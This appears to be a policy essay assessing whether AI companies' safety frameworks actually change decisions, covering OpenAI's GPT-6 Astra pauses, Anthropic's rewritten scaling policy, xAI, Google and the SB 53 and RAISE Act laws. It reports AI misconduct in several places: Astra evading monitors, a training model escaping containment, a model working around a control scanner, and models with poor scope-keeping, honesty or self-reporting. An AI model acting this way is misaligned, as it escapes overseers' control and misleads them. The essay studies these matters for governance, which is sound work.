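The company also judged for itself whether the safeguards were good enough, and the framework gave no outsider a say. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still went ahead, perhaps reasonably, because Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol and, in the company's view, had sufficient safeguards.

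Even without the framework, OpenAI would surely have done something, because it had strong reason to tighten its security after the Hugging Face incident, which the Senate was investigating. But the framework had defined the dangerous ability and listed the consequences before anyone knew which model would reach that level. OpenAI acted when it could not rule that level out, over three weeks before it decided that Astra had reached it. Anthropic had acted on the same kind of uncertainty with Opus 4. OpenAI itself cites a similar response in June 2025, when it strengthened safeguards and expanded testing as its models approached its High threshold for biology.

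### The September pause

On 20 September a research model that OpenAI was training found a gap in the system meant to keep it offline and used the gap to ask an outside chatbot for help with a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment, and its kill switch failed* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand.

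A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a rule for likely breaches of a critical security boundary. If its monitors detected one, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they established within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert fell under that rule, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

The pause that followed was broader than the one in August, covering training, evaluations and any use of the most capable models with tools. It lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI abandoned the model that had escaped and planned to train a new one from scratch. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model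 training environment*. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws before training resumed.

OpenAI did halt training, but in response to an accident. The escape showed that the company's containment did not work, and it would have had to fix that under any policy.

OpenAI may also have paused training out of embarrassment. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*, an Associated Press story, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites. If the pause began on the 20th, as the 11-day figure implies, the disclosures can't have caused it, although they may explain why the public heard about it that day. OpenAI is the only source for the start date.

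A shortage of computing power might also have made a pause easier to accept. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Employees had resigned over safety, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a joint pause with rival companies. A company short of computing power gives up less by stopping a training run, since it can use some of the computers to serve customers. But OpenAI also used a lot of computing power on the break-out tests, so pausing may have freed little.

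On 28 September, with training still stopped, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had expected to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent in completing its tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and of how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Kanchwala described the launch as cancelled, while Beaumont described it as delayed.

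This is the clearest public case of a developer withholding a nearly finished product because of test results. But Jain's "bar" was not one of the published capability thresholds. The announcement also came the day before AI executives, including OpenAI's president, were due to meet President Trump, whose administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. The tests may well have decided the matter, but withholding the product that week was also politically convenient.

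That summer, OpenAI had also paused its staff's use of a new model built to work on its own for long periods. The pause followed incidents like one OpenAI described in July, in which the model knowingly worked around a scanner meant to control it. The company rebuilt the model's safeguards to check whole sequences of actions as well as single steps.

### The reviews OpenAI adopted

By November OpenAI had turned much of its response into standing procedure. Its research models now train in an offline copy of the web, built from stored pages. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job. It can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. The criteria for approving a new training run now include continuous security testing.

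OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Before staff may use the model, it must pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI introduced this requirement for Astra. Before release, the company adds protections against misuse by customers. The review before internal use is the more unusual of the two, because most framework commitments concern release.

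The reviews are supposed to rest on safety cases, which failed to protect the Nimrod. In late September OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases during training, covering technical safeguards, operating practices and how to investigate a model's misbehaviour. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable model brings new and complex behaviour. Unlike the Nimrod team, OpenAI can write the case while the model is still in training, when a bad finding can change the next step. But the Nimrod team had the advantage of assessing an aircraft whose parts stayed the same from one year to the next.

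Outsiders have not yet confirmed how well the new controls work. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have exploited one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Reuters reported in October that OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

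Much of this procedure is also voluntary. The separate framework OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European law covers its released models and only some risks from internal use. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. It could presumably drop these practices without breaking the law.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot intervened at an earlier stage by removing material about cyberattacks from a model's training data to limit misuse, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed only about a sixth of the increase.

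No known law or framework required Moonshot to remove hacking material from its training data. The frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU do not require this of developers, although the EU does require providers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks in some way. Official Chinese guidelines advise developers to exclude sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but they are voluntary and that advice does not mention hacking. Moonshot is not among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared.

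Moonshot did have a practical reason to limit what its model learned. It planned to publish the model's weights, and did so on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, which OpenAI and Anthropic rely on heavily. Limiting what the model learns is one of the few protections a company can release with the weights, though a determined user may be able to train some of the missing abilities back in.

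Moonshot gave up some capability that its competitors' models kept and, as far as outsiders can tell, did so by choice. If it had published a framework in September with a clause on hacking, people would probably have listed the same decision as an example of a framework working.

### Why outsiders can rarely tell

Outsiders rarely learn that a company dropped a model after a bad test result or delayed a launch. Even when they know about an unreleased model, they may not know why the company didn't release it. A safety review may have held back Anthropic's three unreleased models, for example, but they may also have been too expensive to run or meant only for research. If frameworks often stop projects early, the public record understates their effect.

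Companies also decide what to disclose, and they can make their frameworks look stronger than they are by citing safety as the reason for an ordinary delay. Outsiders mostly learn that a company has broken its own rules when the company reports it. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing them, but nobody outside the company could check whether the list was complete.

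Even if companies were perfectly candid, it would still be hard to tell whether a framework had changed a decision. Frameworks call for action when a model becomes dangerous, which is also when managers, employees and governments start to worry. A company with no framework would sometimes add the same filter in the same week. Outsiders could judge a framework's effect better if they could see the launch date planned before a test, the test's result, and the record of the decision that followed. OpenAI has published a good deal about Astra's tests and the company's eventual decision, but not the planned launch date.

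The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, found in February 2026 that there was still little evidence of how well safety frameworks and other ways of managing AI risk work in practice. The report came out before Mythos and all of OpenAI's pauses, which are better examples of companies changing course. But these examples lack a comparison group like the one Bennear had for factories, and there may never be one because there are so few frontier developers.

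### Sorting the cases

The evidence is strongest when a written rule already existed, a specific test result triggered it, and the company treated the affected model differently from others. The table ranks the cases by these criteria, which involves some judgement.

| Case | Type of change | Rule that called for it | Other explanations | Evidence that a framework caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
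| Claude Opus 4 | Safeguards added | ASL-3, for models near the weapons threshold | Reputation; guarding valuable weights | Fairly strong |
| GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards added; hacking access limited; release delayed for an unknown time | Critical threshold for hacking | Hugging Face incident; Senate investigation | Fairly strong for the safeguards, moderate for the delay |
| OpenAI's August pause | Some training halted for two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Critical threshold, in part | Hugging Face incident | Moderate to weak |
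| GPT-6.1 Astra | Release delayed | Internal tests, with no published threshold | Recent accidents; White House meeting | Weak |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and evaluation halted for 11 days; one model abandoned | No published threshold | The escape itself; embarrassment; scarce computing power | Weak |
| Claude Mythos | Access limited | None, according to Anthropic | Fear of attacks; cost of running the model; publicity | None |
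| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Training data removed | None known | Planned release of the weights | None |

The evidence that the frameworks have changed company decisions is strongest for safeguards. A filter or a more secure server costs money, but the company can still sell the model, and it can start the work months ahead if its framework specifies what it will need. The evidence is weaker for more expensive changes. OpenAI stopped training on a large scale only after its models had broken out of their test environments, and in September it did so less than three weeks after releasing a model that it had cleared under its own framework.

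## What happens when a framework stands in the way of a release?

A framework can require measures far more expensive than a filter or a more secure server, such as stopping a training run for months or shelving a finished model. No company is publicly known to have done either because a published threshold required it. Anthropic rewrote its promise to pause before the conditions for pausing were met, and xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit.

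### Anthropic's early changes

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) ends with a list of the changes since then and the company's reasons for most of them.

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance. Its staff instead had to argue from the available evidence that a model was far enough below each threshold. Anthropic explained that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. It also let improvements to a model build up for six months instead of three between full assessments, because three months had left its teams too little time to improve the tests.

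In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It considered this needlessly complex because dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups. That May, it stopped requiring the ASL-3 security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through a stolen model, and that few employees could steal one.

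These reasons are plausible, and the same updates added some requirements, such as comments from outside experts on the assessments. But most of the changes gave Anthropic more discretion, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

### The promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0. The table compares the policy's wording on pauses across versions. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes the 2023 promise. The other early wording comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

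| Period | What Anthropic promised | When it could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it couldn't meet the safety procedures for their level | In an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe |
| From October 2024 | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels" | If a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
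| From February 2026 | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" in two situations that depend on its competitors | In every other situation |
| July 2026 text | The same, adding that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too | In every other situation |

In the first situation, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Anthropic promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, every competitor with a highly capable model can already make that argument, and Anthropic promises to match their safety. The threshold for "highly capable" is high. In version 3.0 it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

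In a companion post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, Mowshowitz points out that neither promise covers a close race against a rival with weaker safeguards, which he considers the most likely case.

Anthropic had been able to loosen its safeguards in response to a rival since 2024, but Williams and Freund explain that its starting point has changed. Under the old policy, it began with strong future safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. Now it begins with weaker ones and will raise them if competitors do, or if it is well ahead. For example, Anthropic used to require that the weights of its most capable models be protected against theft by governments, but now recommends this for the whole industry instead. Anthropic writes of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it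 kept the ASL-3 protections already in place.

### What replaced it

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates. By January 2027, for instance, it wants its staff to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes combined. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress.

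Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all released models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. The company must explain in the report whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and must acknowledge significant risks even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors, must approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to a danger rivals already create. Otherwise, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

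Outside experts have to review a Risk Report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers then receive a nearly complete copy and may publish their criticism, which could embarrass Anthropic but is unlikely to stop a release. Two executives approve the report before it goes to the board, and the reviewers receive it within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic also doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a much more capable model between reports, it only has to publish an analysis of how that model changes the risk assessment. Mowshowitz considers the lack of any checkpoint before release the most serious gap in the policy.

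The Risk Reports do give outsiders more information about internal use than they had before. Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier developer that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it dropped the promise to pause, but came to see it more favourably as they studied it.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it gave the Trust the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers, which makes the reviews more independent. In July it limited access to the completely unredacted reports, which had been open to all staff with regular clearance, to a group of at least 200, because some of the material was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

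### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he argues that the old promise was making it harder for the company to judge risk honestly.

People generally understood the old policy to mean that Anthropic's most capable future models would need protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the abilities that would require this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build it in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND that described the highest level of such security as "currently not possible".

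Finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds would therefore have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. Karnofsky thought the public would have gained little, because other developers would have carried on. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and to declare that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

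Karnofsky also thinks that the distant goals were bad for the work itself. Anthropic's staff had worked urgently on the ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks, which turned out to be achievable. They lost that urgency when they turned to the next level, where the choice seemed to be between long shots that would probably waste money and ordinary improvements that would fall short. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than for a world record.

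His solution was to separate the finding from the consequence. A Risk Report describes the risk but doesn't automatically trigger any action, so its writers can admit that a model is dangerous without shutting down the company's main business.

Critics replied in the comments on Karnofsky's post. One of them, whom Mowshowitz identifies as aysja, accepted his description but drew the opposite conclusion. Aysja argued that if the prospect of a pause tempts a company to understate a danger, the company is badly placed to govern itself, and removing the pause only lets it release the dangerous model openly. Aysja added that the conflict between safety and revenue will grow as models improve. Karnofsky answered that he was describing a psychological pressure, not orders from executives. He wrote that people feel a similar pressure whenever they have to admit a mistake, and that nobody takes this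 as proof that an organisation can't govern itself.

Karnofsky's account is valuable evidence because it doesn't flatter his employer. It also supports more than one remedy. A company can make the finding less burdensome, as Anthropic did, or have someone make it who has nothing to lose. Karnofsky says the past judgments were reasonable, but he is one of the people under pressure, and outsiders can't check his claim.

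Another dispute concerns whether Anthropic broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. When a critic complained publicly that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had only been explaining its conditions, not promising that Anthropic would never change them. Karnofsky wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but people chose jobs and supported the company partly because they believed the policy would hold.

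### Why expensive thresholds are hard to measure honestly

Any company whose own staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold faces a version of Karnofsky's problem. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, isn't sure whether its new model has crossed a threshold. Let *q* be the chance that it has, *C* the cost of declaring it crossed, and *H* what Larkfield would lose if it denied this and was wrong. If its managers care only about money, they will declare the threshold crossed when *q* × *H* is greater than *C*.

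Suppose *H* is $1 billion. If crossing the threshold means adding a $20 million filter, the managers will add it once they see a 2% chance that the model is dangerous. If it means a 180-day pause at $5 million a day, *C* is $900 million, and they won't declare the threshold crossed until they are 90% sure. If it means a one-year pause, *C* is about $1.8 billion, and they won't declare it crossed even when they are certain. The threshold is the same in all three cases, but the managers demand more evidence as the cost of crossing it rises.

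A team that fears what testing will show can, without lying, choose an easier test, spend less time drawing out the model's abilities, or read an unclear result generously. The evidence on biological weapons is unclear enough to allow this. Anthropic says its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and better models are available by the time such studies finish.

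The known cases fit this pattern. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 before it was sure they were necessary, and OpenAI rated Astra at its highest level for hacking. Both companies could still release their models within weeks. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when it expected the next thresholds to delay it by years.

A company can also relieve the pressure by redefining the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to show that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed one of its thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Version 3.0 of its policy, published the same month, removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, for dramatically faster AI progress. Anthropic also stopped promising the written case for safety that the lower threshold had required. Karnofsky had been working towards the new policy for a year,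 so Opus 4.6 can't have been the original reason for it.

The remaining threshold has also been hard to define, and Anthropic changed its definition in April and again in July. Under the July definition, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The threshold is not crossed if progress stays level only because AI tools are making up for a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic argues that this matches the danger it is worried about, which is AI progress that keeps accelerating. But AI could still be doing a great deal of the company's research without crossing the threshold.

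There is some evidence that companies are more cautious when crossing a threshold has milder consequences, as Karnofsky hoped. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, reports that Anthropic concluded its later models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 could help make known biological or chemical weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones. The company added protections against both. If crossing the second threshold had meant a long pause, Anthropic might have been slower to act as if the models were close to it. However, the finding that the models fell short of that threshold had very little effect on which protections the company added.

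### xAI and Google

Anthropic changed its rule before it had to choose between the rule and a model, whereas xAI kept its rule and released a model that broke it. In August 2025, xAI's framework required that a model lie less than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, before it could be released. The same month, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%.

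xAI published that figure itself. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use a coding model much as a general assistant. There is something to this, since MASK doesn't test programming. But programmers also need the truth from a model, for instance about whether its code passed the tests. And if coding models deserved a different limit, xAI could have written one into the framework before it had a model that needed it.

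The breach is unusually clear because xAI had set a numerical limit, so outsiders could compare 71.9 with 50. If the company had promised only "acceptable levels" of honesty, it could have released the same model and said that it had complied. Companies that write precise limits therefore open themselves to criticism that vaguer competitors avoid. OpenAI, for instance, could deny that it had broken its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex partly because people disagreed about what the wording required.

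Google's case concerns when a company has to test again. In February 2026 it released an update to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer reasoning before it answers, and relied on safety evaluations of an earlier model. Reusing old results is sensible if an update changes little, because a full set of tests takes time and most updates are small. But Deep Think is meant to solve problems that the ordinary model can't, and some of those could be in biology or hacking. If a company decides for itself when a model is new enough to test, it can avoid an unwelcome result by not testing.

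### Exceptions written in advance

Many frameworks are loose enough that a company rarely has to break them, partly because executives usually have the final say, as they do over most of Anthropic's Risk Reports and the decisions that follow from them.

Companies can also avoid their frameworks' requirements through clauses about competitors. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

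Karnofsky had recommended such clauses before he joined Anthropic, so that a careful developer wouldn't have to stop while a careless one took the lead. But if each company is allowed to weaken its safeguards when another does, the least careful company can end up setting the standard for all of them. Williams and Freund add that a company relying on such a clause has a reason to argue that its own model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot.

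Companies also promise safeguards that they haven't yet specified. In 2023, Anthropic left its standards for the most dangerous models largely undefined and hoped to fill them in as it learned more. That was reasonable, since nobody knew what such models would be like. But it meant that the company had to write the demanding part of its promise just when it would have to comply with it. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have made the higher standards easy to meet, but it decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy and openly dropped the commitment instead.

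In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how companies manage AI risk, scored how demanding twelve companies' frameworks are. It used 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises responsibility for them. In the December 2025 version, the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so even the strongest framework lacked much of what competitors' frameworks already included.

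SaferAI found that companies generally didn't specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. METR found that eight of twelve frameworks give conditions for stopping development. These findings are compatible because a company can promise to stop "if safeguards are inadequate" without naming the capability level at which it would apply that test, and such a promise is easy to keep. Both studies compare documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its framework suggests.

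SaferAI finished that version before Anthropic rewrote its policy. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. In the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reported that companies had weakened their promises to pause. They may have been copying Anthropic or all responding to the same competition.

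### Can one company keep an expensive promise alone?

Anthropic's main defence is that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so the argument is a forecast.

A company can make moderate sacrifices even when its competitors don't. In 2026 OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. None of these decisions ruined the company that made it. But they lasted for weeks or months, and Karnofsky was worried about a pause lasting years. No frontier developer has tried one, and he doubts that any company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.

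It is also uncertain how much a pause by one company would reduce the danger. A developer with a long lead could use the time to improve its safeguards before anyone caught up, and Anthropic still promises to delay in that case. In a close race, rivals would soon release something similar. Williams and Freund think a pause might still have convinced governments that the danger was serious. But Karnofsky thinks that as long as the evidence is ambiguous, most people would believe the company was raising a false alarm, and a real alarm later might be less effective.

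Even some of Anthropic's harshest critics don't think it should have kept its old promise. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, although he wants the company held to account for having made it. He would like Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but thinks stopping because of the old policy would just look like self-sabotage.

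The argument from competition is fairly convincing for a pause of years but much weaker for less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or required the board's approval before it released any model above a certain level of ability. Neither would have put it far behind its competitors. It could also have promised to wait for its outside reviewers before a major release, which would take about 30 days on its own timetable. Competition doesn't explain why Anthropic didn't adopt a short pause like this when it gave up the open-ended one.

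A law could bind all competitors to the most expensive commitments at once. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's own logic implies that it should campaign harder for this. But Karnofsky has noticed in policy discussions that lawmakers find it much easier to require what AI companies already do. If companies won't adopt an expensive safeguard until the law requires it of everyone, and lawmakers won't require it until companies have shown that it's workable, neither will act first.

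## Does a legal duty to follow one's own safety plan bind?

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as most were already doing. Since the law took effect on 1 January 2026, a company that breaks its framework also breaks the law. But the company still writes the framework and can rewrite it. By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each written a framework to comply with the law and kept their more demanding promises in a separate document.

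### What each clause of SB 53 can stop

The main duties apply to companies that have trained a frontier model, or started to, and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm counts only if it involves the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

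The words "comply with" make the biggest difference. Suppose Larkfield breaks its promise and releases its model with a filter that lets through 1 in 10 dangerous requests instead of 1 in 100. Before 2026 it would mainly have risked bad publicity. Now the state's Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million per violation. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), METR's guide for staff at AI companies, calls the commitments in these frameworks "legally binding". But SB 53 doesn't let the state block the release, so the penalty can only come afterwards.

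The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. Larkfield would break the law if it left out thresholds, but probably not if it set them so high that no model would reach them for years. On outside assessors, OpenAI wrote in its framework for the law that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a promise it could keep without asking anyone.

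Under one of the ten topics, the company must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". This can stop a company from skipping a promised review, but not from reviewing an alarming result and releasing the model anyway, just as the Forest Service could have read about the mule deer and still approved the ski resort. The clause covers internal use, which most company commitments leave out, but the law doesn't define "extensively". A company could let a few hundred engineers use a model for a month and claim that this was a trial, not extensive use.

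The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For a large developer, the report includes summaries of the risk assessments, their results and how far outsiders were involved. The duty can stop a company from selling a model while keeping its test results entirely to itself, but it doesn't prevent the release of a model with bad results.

A substantially modified model needs a new report too, but each company's own framework explains how it decides whether a change is substantial. Google, for example, relied on old tests when it updated Deep Think. It defended this to the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, by saying that Deep Think ran on the earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro. Google later added that it had run further safety tests. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article on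 the Midas Project's findings, Gallagher points out that the update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

For models that only the company's staff use, the state gets less information and the public gets none. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The office keeps these summaries confidential. An official who read about a serious risk could warn colleagues, but SB 53 doesn't let the office order the company to address it.

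A company can change its framework at any time but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Larkfield could therefore loosen its limit on 30 September, release the model on 1 October and publish the new limit at the end of October. The Attorney General might argue that the earlier published version still applied at release, and the law doesn't settle the point. The justification doesn't have to convince anyone. The clause does stop a company from weakening its framework in secret, and managers may prefer to fix the filter rather than explain publicly why they relaxed a limit the day before a launch.

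SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If Larkfield's engineers never ran a test and the company reports that the model passed it, the exemption won't protect the company. It probably would protect a company that interpreted an unclear result in its own favor, which is the more likely problem because so many results are unclear. To show bad faith, the Attorney General would usually need internal messages or a witness.

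### New York's version

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the first version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and a requirement for a yearly outside audit, according to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a comparison of the New York and California laws by the law firm Cooley. Most of the final text copies California's law. Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

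The remaining differences, taken from SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, mostly make New York's law somewhat stricter.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must do | Describe how the company "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten topics |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened |
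| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator agrees to |
| Registration | None | The company must file a statement before it develops, releases or operates a frontier model in the state |
| Who can add requirements | The legislature | The legislature, or a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
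| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

A company may not operate a frontier model in New York without a current registration statement. This rule resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let the office refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, and the statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is small compared with the $5 million a day that Larkfield loses by delaying.

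The new office matters more. It can make rules to implement the Act, including further reporting requirements, and it can require companies to send it their frameworks. It could use its rulemaking power to specify what "in detail" means, for example by requiring a company to state the test result at which it would add a safeguard. That would make the company's promise much easier to check. The office also charges developers for its running costs, so it may be able to hire people who can judge a framework. Food inspectors generally couldn't judge food companies' safety plans.

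New York's regulator probably couldn't use its rulemaking power to set a maximum level of risk. Lawmakers removed the limit on releases from the Act, and a company would argue that the regulator was restoring it without authority. The USDA lost a similar argument over its *Salmonella* limits. Still, New York's regulator can respond to an evasive framework by writing a more specific rule, while California's would have to wait for the legislature.

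### The first test: GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as its first model at the High level for hacking under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three kinds of test behind this decision: solving puzzles from professional hacking competitions, finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and attacking a simulated network from start to finish. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High level, but it could no longer rule this out.

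OpenAI added safeguards against people misusing the model. Fortune (2026) lists safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced abilities. The dispute was about the framework's safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required these safeguards for a model at the High level for hacking, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them.

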